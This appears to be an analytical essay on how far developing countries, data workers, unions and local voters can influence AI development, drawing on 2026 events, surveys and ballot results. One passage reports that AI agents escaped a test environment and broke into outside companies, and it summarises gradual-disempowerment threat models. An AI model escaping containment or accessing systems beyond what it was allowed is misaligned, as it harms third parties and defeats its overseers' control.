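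To secure its supplies in advance, the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. The founding declaration is non-binding, and the first round of funding should pay for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American AI models. Some countries whose minerals and ports the United States wants are therefore asking it for assurances, which suggests that they don't think they have the stronger bargaining position.

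Chip assembly gives Malaysia less leverage over AI than its market share suggests. The country is usually estimated to do about 13 percent of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, so a stoppage would disrupt many industries. But Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips and does much of their packaging too. Malaysia has mainly used its position to attract more factories, and threatening to stop work would put those factories at risk.

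A government has more power over a data centre once the company has built it. Before construction, the company can choose another country, so governments compete on price and speed. Danish reports that construction in Vietnam costs $5.5–8.4 million per megawatt, among the lowest figures in the region. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site costs $550–840 million, and the owner can't move the building. The government could then raise taxes or restrict electricity, but this might deter future investors. It also has to consider residents, who may not want the site at all.

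Governments have used their power over markets at least once. In January 2026 Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexually explicit fake images. Responding quickly to a particular harm is quite different from trying to change how a company trains its next model. VPNs weaken such blocks, as Abungu and colleagues warn, but perhaps less than they suggest, because a bank is unlikely to pay for a service its own government has banned, even if a teenager may get around the ban.

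Danish also regards data as an asset, because companies need local data to make their products useful in the Global South. But in an analysis Danish cites, more than 90 percent of AI training datasets came from Europe and North America and fewer than 4 percent from Africa. Companies have evidently built powerful models with very little African data, so withholding it might make AI worse at Yoruba or Swahili without delaying AGI.

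### What happens when Washington withdraws a model?

In June 2026, countries that import AI learned how dependent they were. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on security grounds. The ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended the models for everyone. The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies return to Mythos, then allowed Anthropic to restore general access about two weeks after the ban began.

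In Bove's account, the American government and an American company settled the matter, and no importing country's decisions affected the result. Those countries may have influence later, because the episode gave them a reason to look for alternatives. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the embargo damaged the administration's effort to export American AI, at a time when other countries increasingly want systems under their own control.

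Chinese models are the obvious alternative. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, pointed out that American export controls don't apply to them and expected many of them to match Fable 5 within months. Chinese developers also publish many models for anyone to download. Participants at a Brookings discussion in July said these releases had done more to build capacity in other countries than China's diplomatic promises had.

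A downloadable model reduces the damage that Washington can do to a country by cutting off access, because nobody can recall a copy that a ministry already runs on its own computers. That makes it easier for the country to reject Washington's terms. But the model isn't leverage in the sense used here, because the country that downloads it withholds nothing from the developer.

Access to the next version is less certain. The same participants noticed that Chinese companies were becoming more selective about what they published and when, for commercial reasons. A country that relied entirely on their free models would exchange one foreign supplier for another, though on better terms. It would also need computing power to run them. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent,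 leaving about 10 percent for all other countries.

### A UN majority and what it can do

Tuvalu's vote counts as much as America's in the UN General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The United States later objected to the panel and in February 2026 forced a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, which it lost by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

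Paraguay cast the only other vote against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Most developing countries that voted were on the same side, but not all. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been held and called for developing countries to have a fair part in AI governance.

The panel would probably have won approval even if every developing country had abstained, because the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, also welcomed it. But developing countries could have blocked it by voting against it, and their support left the United States almost alone.

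Their influence is easier to see in the panel's design and subject matter. Its members come from all five UN regions, and one of its two chairs is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Its preliminary report describes the global AI divide as a matter of who can influence the technology as well as who can use it. The panel also warned that safeguards aren't keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). But the chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

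The dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 sent delegations, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs' summary recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so developing countries got their priorities onto the agenda.

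Getting other countries to act on them will be harder. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that the UN process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China. It can help other countries agree on common standards. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Abungu and colleagues estimate that highly capable AI could arrive less than three years later.

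### India's summit

India has the world's largest population, a large technology industry and a market that AI companies want. In February 2026 it held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began in Britain and the first in the Global South. About 118 countries took part, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Ninety countries and two international organisations endorsed the final declaration, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

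China and the United States both endorsed the summit's statement, although TIME found China all but absent from the summit and the United States had refused to sign the previous year's statement. Persuading them both was a diplomatic success for India, but the new statement requires very little of them. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions AGI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

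As host of the summit, India affected what the governments discussed. The declaration promotes affordable access, shared resources and skills, and notes a voluntary charter for spreading AI more widely. These subjects would probably have received less attention under a different host. But no company had to change, delay or explain a training run because of the summit.

The summit's commercial results may matter more. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a "$200 billion boost" for India, and TIME described the event as partly a trade fair. Investment on that scale could eventually give India more bargaining power, because companies would have expensive buildings there as well as customers, but it also gives the Indian government a reason to avoid antagonizing those companies.

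### The Gulf states as investors and hosts

The Gulf states belong to the Group of 77, but unlike most of its members, they combine cheap energy and space for data centres with government funds that invest in American AI companies. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would use five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a large city.

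The Gulf states have more leverage over AGI development than most developing countries because they can redirect money and capacity that AI companies want. The US government can limit that leverage, since their data centres need American chips, which require export licences. The Gulf governments have used their position to get computing power and a share of the profits, so they have more reason to help AI companies expand than to slow them down.

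The UAE also funds AI development in other countries. Danish describes the UAE's agreement with Ghana, reportedly worth $1 billion, to build a centre for innovation and AI that would provide infrastructure and training. Ghana may get a better deal from the UAE than it could from an American company, but it would still depend on foreign money. Both countries count as part of the Global South, so a scenario that treated the Global South as a single actor would hide the relationship between them.

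### Small and low-income countries

The government of a small country with no important mineral has little to withhold, but it can still vote, chair meetings and join coalitions. El Salvador's UN ambassador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a commission that brings heads of state together with executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

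These positions give countries access to powerful people, and sometimes a chance to propose something practical. Costa Rica, which is small but not poor, suggested in Geneva that countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways of reporting AI incidents. Chatham House considers this achievable. Such an agreement would help a software company in a small country sell abroad without proving to each regulator separately that its products are safe, but it wouldn't give Costa Rica any control over the development of AGI.

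Participation is uneven. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries are listed as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, and Nigeria and South Africa aren't among them. A poor country may also lack the money it needs to keep its vote at the UN. At the meeting where it appointed the scientific panel, the General Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough of their overdue contributions to be allowed to vote.

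African governments are trying to overcome their individual weakness by sharing resources. In 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the G20 set up the AI for Africa initiative with the African Union, a voluntary platform meant to improve access to computing power, training, data and digital infrastructure. A separate African "AI factory" initiative develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies, so customers such as hospitals need not pay more when their currency loses value. Brazil plans to support 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

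The main value of these measures would be protection in case Washington withdrew the best American models again. A clinic in Kigali, for example, could keep working with a downloaded model on shared African computers, provided the computers were running by then. The measures would not let Africa compete with OpenAI or take anything away from it.

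## Can workers influence the course of AI development?

Most governments in the Global South have little that AI companies need, but workers can at least stop working. Labour-focused critics of AGI scenarios think the scenarios overlook this. They object that the scenarios hide the human work AI depends on, so that models seem to improve through algorithms and chips alone, and that people who lose their jobs do nothing about it. *AI 2027* is open to both criticisms, since nobody in it refuses to record training data, and displaced workers accept compensation without bargaining.

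Critics can be right that AI relies on hidden work but overestimate the power this gives workers. AI may depend on data workers as a group, but a company that can quickly replace any one of them has little reason to fear them. When workers do win something, they might change the pace of AI development or how employers use AI, or they might only get better pay and compensation.

### How many data workers are there, and what do they earn?

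Nobody knows how many people do data work. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) attributes most of the labour behind AI to underpaid people on online platforms, but doesn't count them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union for Google workers, and the campaign group TechEquity, estimates that probably tens of thousands of people train the main models. The hiring company Deel counted more than 70,000 AI trainers at over 600 organisations, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*.

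Both figures are probably too low for data work as a whole, because Kenya's Data Labelers Association alone reports training around 30,000 workers in six months. The World Bank's much larger figure of 435 million, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), covers everyone who earns money through labour platforms, including taxi drivers and couriers.

Outsourcing makes the workforce hard to count. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of data work. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which suppliers they had used for their AI models.

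The best recent figures on pay come from two small surveys. For WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), 57 Kenyan data workers reported their previous month's earnings from their main platform or employer. The women averaged about 21,850 shillings (roughly $170) and the men about 26,100 (roughly $200). Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but none of the women and only two in ten of the men reached WageIndicator's "living tariff", which includes costs that self-employed people pay themselves, such as internet access and insurance. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week.

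In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of them relied on public assistance. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays its recorders $100 an hour. Just over half of the surveyed workers believed they were training AI to replace other people, and 36 percent thought they would be replaced themselves.

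Workers' organisations helped find the respondents for both surveys, so people with grievances may be over-represented. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) also surveyed Kenyan data workers and has the same limitation, because it recruited them through a collective's messaging channel.

Data work can harm workers' mental health as well as pay poorly. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia, now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, describes his former routine. He spent eight hours a day annotating pornography, then started a second job in which he posed as an AI sex chatbot and exchanged messages with lonely strangers. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

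Few of these workers seem to want the industry to stop. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), based on research with a union of African data workers, found that they object to exploitative conditions, not to the work itself. Many of the American workers also want to keep their jobs, because they can work from home at hours that fit around illness or family. A data workers' strike in an AGI scenario would therefore be more realistic if it were about pay and contracts rather than halting AGI.

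### What data workers have won

In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. The Data Labelers Association, which has 1,100 members, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. The outsourcing company CloudFactory now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects, a modest improvement that WageIndicator links to its own publicity.

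American workers who rated Google's AI for the contractor Appen won a bigger pay rise, from $10 to $14.50 an hour, after organising with help from the Alphabet Workers Union. A year later, in 2024, Google ended Appen's contract and moved the work to other suppliers. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and Silva doesn't show that the organising caused the decision, but workers at the next supplier could naturally conclude that it did.

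Kenyan moderators have had more success in court than in bargaining, although it has taken years. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, traces the dispute to May 2022, when Daniel Motaung sued Meta and its contractor Sama over working conditions and alleged union busting. Meta decided to close the moderation centre the following January, and 183 moderators then sued for unfair dismissal. Meta argued that it did not employ them, but a judge held that it was their "true employer". In September 2024, the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to continue.

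The labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in April 2026, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). But campaigners were still demanding compensation for data workers in November, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

Meanwhile, Meta ended another large contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Data Labelers Association has almost exactly that many members.

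Silva's research helps explain why data workers struggle to use their leverage. A single technology company may provide 14 to 48 percent of a supplier's revenue, while itself buying from many suppliers. When Meta bought 49 percent of the data-labelling company Scale AI in 2025, Google quickly announced that it would stop using Scale, reportedly to keep its plans from Meta. Google's business had been worth about $150 million to Scale. A customer that can drop such a large supplier can presumably cope with a strike at a smaller one.

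A strike at many suppliers at once would be more serious, and data workers have begun to organise across borders. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes the launch of Data Workers United, a network with members in Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States. More than a hundred people attended its first online event in November 2026, and the network hopes to hold a world congress in autumn 2027. A philanthropic organisation in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funds Data Workers United, so it does not yet depend on members' dues as a union would.

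The law has also moved in data workers' favour. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted its first treaty on platform work by 406 votes to 8. According to Human Rights Watch, it covers data labelling and content moderation and protects the right of workers to bargain collectively, even if they are classed as self-employed. It also entitles workers to a written explanation when an algorithm cuts off their pay or account. But the treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and the United States voted against it. In Kenya, a court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

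All these gains concern pay, contracts and legal rights. None of the disputes is known to have delayed a model or changed what a company did with one.

### Writers, dockworkers and performers

Some workers outside the AI industry have won more control over how their employers use AI and other automation. Three American contracts are the clearest examples.

| Dispute | What workers withheld | Terms on AI or automation |
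|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Scripts, for 148 days | Studios can't make writers use AI or treat AI text as source material, and must tell writers when material they receive came from AI |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024–25 | Cargo handling, for three days | No fully automated equipment; new semi-automated cranes must come with jobs for dockworkers |
| Video game performers, 2024–25 | Voice and motion-capture work, for almost 11 months | Companies need consent to use a digital replica, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike |

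The rule about source material protects writers' pay and credit. Without it, a studio could have generated a poor script with AI, hired a writer to fix it, and paid the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers can still use AI if the studio agrees. The union reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts is illegal, but it did not win a ban on the practice.

The dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas in October 2024 and went back to work after employers offered a 62 percent pay rise over six years. They left automation for later talks, with a January deadline and the threat of another strike. President-elect Trump publicly backed the dockworkers in December, and the employers settled the following month. Most of the machinery in dispute was cranes rather than modern AI, but workers face the same bargaining problem with AI.

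In all three disputes, workers changed how employers use technology, and the dockworkers also won a lot of money. None of the disputes slowed AI development. A contract with Disney or a port operator doesn't bind OpenAI, and Hollywood is too small a customer for its restrictions to affect how much AI companies invest.

Later disputes have been more defensive, mainly concerning jobs and compensation. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin went on strike over a plan to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, who do AI training and other work for Meta, struck for union recognition, higher wages and better redundancy terms, according to Silva.

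The same month, Hyundai's union in South Korea warned that no humanoid robot would enter a factory without its agreement. Hyundai plans to use the robots first in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union has no members. The union may keep the robots out of Hyundai's Ulsan plant for years without slowing their development.

Workers who make AI chips could affect the pace of development more directly. Samsung's largest union held the company's first strike in July 2024 and said it aimed to disrupt chip production. Samsung reported no disruption, and the strikers returned within weeks without a deal. They wanted higher pay and more leave, so any slowdown in AI development would have been a side effect.

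### What did the employees' letter change?

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that Kokotajlo found encouraging. It asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324.

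This was an unusual form of labour action because some of the bosses signed too, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI development may one day speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. The employees were pressing the government more than their employers, and they did not threaten to strike or resign.

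OpenAI paused its own model training that summer, but probably not because of the letter. On 21 July, a week before the letter, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Altman said the break-in had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt, but he would have had good reason to say this even without the letter.

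The letter may have had a slower effect on politics. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law under which companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. More than a thousand people inside the industry had signed the letter, which could have made such proposals easier to voice. But Amodei had worried about AI risk for years, and the July break-in had already alarmed people. There is no good evidence yet that the letter changed the pace of AI development.

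AI company staff have achieved more when they threatened to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days. The staff of OpenBrain in *AI 2027* save their CEO in much the same way. OpenAI's employees showed they could overturn a major board decision, but they used this power to restore the company's leader rather than to slow its research. If anything, they weakened the board that was supposed to restrain him.

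Staff have also tried to influence how customers use AI. Thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The issue returned in 2026, after the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the same uses, as TechRadar reported in *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway, with its own stated limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The staff letter may have encouraged those limits, but public criticism or the company's existing views may also explain them.

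### What happens when employers no longer need the strikers?

The strongest argument against lasting worker power is that strikes work only while employers need labour. If AI can do a job as well as the workers can, the employer loses nothing when they strike.

Employers could stop fearing strikes well before AI can do the whole job. Suppose an insurer's claims staff produce $1 million worth of work a week and earn $400,000. A strike costs the insurer $600,000 a week, because it loses the work but saves the wages. Now suppose AI can do 70 percent of the work at almost no cost. During a strike the insurer loses only $300,000 worth of work and still saves $400,000 in wages, so it is $100,000 better off. It would break even if AI could do 60 percent of the work. An insurer in that position would probably cut jobs without waiting for a strike.

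This calculation assumes that the work divides neatly, but it often doesn't. If no claim can be paid without a licensed adjuster's signature, a few adjusters could stop the whole business, and partial automation might make them more powerful. Similarly, shipping containers eliminated most dock jobs in the twentieth century, but the remaining dockworkers could still shut down the East Coast's ports. Full automation would eliminate even those jobs.

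In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from workplaces to society as a whole. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. This dependence gives institutions an incentive to treat people reasonably well, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over these roles.

Workers could lose their influence without anyone planning it. A manager who keeps expensive human staff loses business to a competitor who doesn't. Laid-off workers can turn to their government, but by then it may collect most of its taxes from AI companies and listen to them instead. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence without any single dramatic advance in AI, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe.

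*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AGI to oil. Economists speak of a "resource curse" in countries where the government relies on oil revenue and has little reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have a similar effect, because powerful people would earn their money from AI and have less reason to invest in anybody else. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to automate increasingly senior jobs.

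Some early evidence supports that order. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites a Stanford study in which employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers. Economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused.

One objection is that these writers leave too little room for people to react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that several gradual scenarios, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, assume AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. Slow change gives people many chances to interrupt it, but it may never give them an obvious day to strike. For example, a company that hires no trainees this year hasn't dismissed anybody, so nobody has an immediate reason to walk out.

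Kulveit and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable. They call for regulation, international coordination and new ways to strengthen human influence. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and build tools that make people more productive instead of replacing them. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether people will act while employers and governments still need them.

### Can workers fix their gains in place first?

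Workers could use the power they have now to secure something that will last after their labour loses its value. Pensioners show this is possible. They can't strike, yet many governments hesitate to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote and are legally entitled to the money. Similarly, Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund.

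Neither example fully answers *Gradual Disempowerment*. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, and pensioners live in countries where other people's work pays for the state. No society has tested whether rights survive when the government and the rich need hardly anybody. People also have to enforce laws, and AI might replace some of the police officers and officials who could refuse to help a government break them.

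How long workers keep a gain depends partly on its form. Contracts are the easiest to win and usually the first to expire. The Hollywood writers' contract ran until May 2026, and the dockworkers' runs until September 2030. If employers need far fewer dockworkers by then, the union will have to defend the same clause with a much weaker strike threat. A contract also doesn't bind a new company that employs no union members.

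A law can cover those companies and has no set expiry date, though a later government can repeal it. Ownership might last longer. A worker with shares in an AI company receives dividends whether or not anybody needs her work, and voting shares would also give her some control. Money alone, such as the citizens' dividend in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would not give her that control.

The video game performers' contract lets them withdraw consent for their digital replicas during a strike, which stops a studio from carrying on with their synthetic voices. This works only if the studio needs a particular actor's voice, because it could otherwise use a wholly invented one. But the contract shows that a union can gain leverage by withholding permission instead of labour, and data workers could in principle demand similar rights over their recordings.

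Few unions have bargained for this kind of lasting control. Wages were the main demand in many of these disputes, and a data worker in Nairobi earning $200 a month can hardly afford to give up a pay rise today for voting shares that might matter in 2035.

### How long would workers have?

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will replace workers. Tawil sorts them into three camps: the alarmed, who expect AI to replace much office work within about ten years; the patient, who expect gradual change over several decades; and the excited, who expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Amodei, one of the alarmed, thinks AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", expect its main economic effects to take decades.

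A union's prospects depend heavily on who is right. If the patient are right, dockworkers on six-year contracts could bargain over automation about five times in the next 30 years and learn from their mistakes. If Amodei is right, junior office workers, few of whom have a union, might get one round of bargaining or none. If the excited are right, employers will still need labour, and the argument that strikes will stop working becomes much weaker.

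In early 2026, tests of AI at work gave reasons for both alarm and patience. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a human's 83 percent of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take several days, and the best system matched human quality on only 4.17 percent of them. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had already worked out what needed doing, which is often a large part of a real job.

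Results since then have weakened doubts about what AI can do. Tawil cites ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, as evidence for patience. The best models scored under 1 percent when it launched in March 2026. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard version and 100 percent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

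Those who favour patience can still argue that employers will be slow to adopt AI. Factories took more than 40 years to reorganise around electricity, and today's companies have to deal with incompatible software, professional licences and unclear legal liability. These obstacles don't disappear when a model improves, although a sufficiently capable AI might help to remove some of them.

Tawil does not list strikes among the obstacles, although the dockworkers' contract is a recent example of workers delaying automation. The alarmed do mention unions, arguing that AI appeals to employers partly because it will never join one. The labour critique therefore applies to employment forecasts as well as to AGI scenarios. A forecaster who included organised resistance would probably expect somewhat slower job losses in ports, film and car manufacturing, and little difference in offices without unions.

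Workers will also lose their leverage at different times. Even people alarmed about AI expect construction jobs to be safe for the immediate future, and AI companies need construction workers to build data centres. In a few years, an electricians' strike might delay a new model when a strike by junior lawyers would barely inconvenience their firm. But electricians may have little reason to strike, because the building boom gives them plenty of well-paid work.

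## Have voters and civil society slowed or redirected AI development?

A company needs land, power and usually a permit to build a data centre, so residents have a chance to block it. In *AI 2027*, the American public disapproves of OpenBrain and demonstrates but can't agree on a demand, and no residents try to block the data centres. In 2026, residents across the United States organised against real data centres, and many of them won.

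A march only expresses an opinion, while a refused permit changes a local decision and a federal law would change national policy. Residents could delay AGI most directly by reducing the leading AI companies' computing capacity, but none of these actions necessarily does that.

### What voters decided on 3 November 2026

On midterm election day, Americans voted on 41 local data centre measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them. They lost in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

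*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures against data centres that voters approved and 13 in favour of data centres that voters defeated, so CNBC wasn't quite right to describe all 41 measures as restrictions. Their legal effects range from a permanent ban to none.

| What opponents won | Number | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | No data centres in the area |
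| Partial bans | 12 | No large data centres, or none with narrow exceptions |
| Moratoriums | 3 | No new development for six months |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Building only on land zoned for a compatible use |
| Voter approval | 2 | Residents vote on certain large projects |
| Financial guarantees | 1 | Developers who want certain tax breaks must give the community guarantees |
| Defeat of binding measures for data centres | 6 | Five sites stay closed to data centres; one village loses its agreed terms for negotiating with a developer |
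| Advisory votes | 9 | None |

Thirty-one of the 40 victories had legal force. All seven measures in Illinois were advisory, although the state has more than 200 operating data centres. Ohio, which has a similar number, held 21 of the 41 votes. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus for training AI would use 40 times that much, but a regional hospital group could probably still build a data centre for its servers.

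Voters had already favoured limits on data centres in all six local votes held that year before November. Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, and only another vote can lift the ban.

But a city's ban applies only within that city, and new rules often come too late to affect projects already under way. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by two to one to require voter approval before the city can offer tax incentives to large projects. By then, builders were already working there on a 1.3-gigawatt data centre for Oracle and OpenAI, due to open in 2028.

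Very little of this opposition concerns AGI, and most of the complaints would apply equally to data centres that don't run AI. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had fought for years.

### How much construction have opponents stopped?

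Estimates of the value of cancelled data center projects differ by a factor of two. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers cancelled about $130 billion of projects in the third quarter after sustained local opposition. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites $64 billion for the same quarter from another tracker, Relae. Data Center Watch, a research project, counts delayed projects together with blocked ones in its totals for the first half of the year (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*; TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

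| Tracker | Period in 2026 | Projects | Value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July–September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |
| Heatmap | July–September | Not given | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | January to early October | Not given | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |

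The rows can't be added together because a project delayed in March might appear again as a cancellation in August. Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, describes the whole second-quarter total as blocked, but some of the delayed projects may still go ahead.

Relae's figures best show who stopped each project. Of the 16 projects stopped that quarter, up from seven a year earlier, local governments formally refused seven and blocked four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The 11 government decisions are clear cases of residents getting their way. Withdrawals are harder to interpret, because a developer that blames local opposition may also have been unable to get enough power.

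Heatmap considers its figure an undercount, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. But Heatmap and Data Center Watch both sell research on this opposition, so they have some commercial interest in the opposition looking serious.

The $260 billion in cancellations is modest compared with all planned construction. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of investment in 3,146 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, of which the cancellations would be roughly 9 percent. Heatmap's comparison with the $800 billion or more that the largest technology companies expected to invest in 2026 overstates the cancellations' relative size, because the money for a large campus would have been spent over several years.

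Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that data centre construction also reached a record in the first half of 2026. But vacancy in the main American markets fell to 1.4 percent, and local approval became an obstacle to building, alongside power and fibre connections. A company that loses a site can't easily rent space elsewhere when so little is vacant, so even a few refusals could cause delays.

It is unclear how long those delays last and how much residents are responsible for them. An analysis by Sightline Climate, cited in Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion*, estimated that 30–50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 might be late. It listed power shortages and permits as causes, along with opposition. None of these figures measures how many AI chips have no building to house them or how many training runs have been postponed.

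### The pause in Texas

Governor Greg Abbott of Texas caused the largest interruption, though he was not trying to stop AI. On 3 August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. According to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026), the grid operator then delayed its review of new connections. The requests totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, set in 2023, so any governor would have wanted to know which projects were real.

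Abbott also told environmental regulators to stop approving permits for data centres. The order could have delayed about 300 large projects but did not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The regulators resumed work on permits two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for re-election in November, Foxhall reported in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The grid operator had aimed to finish its separate audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

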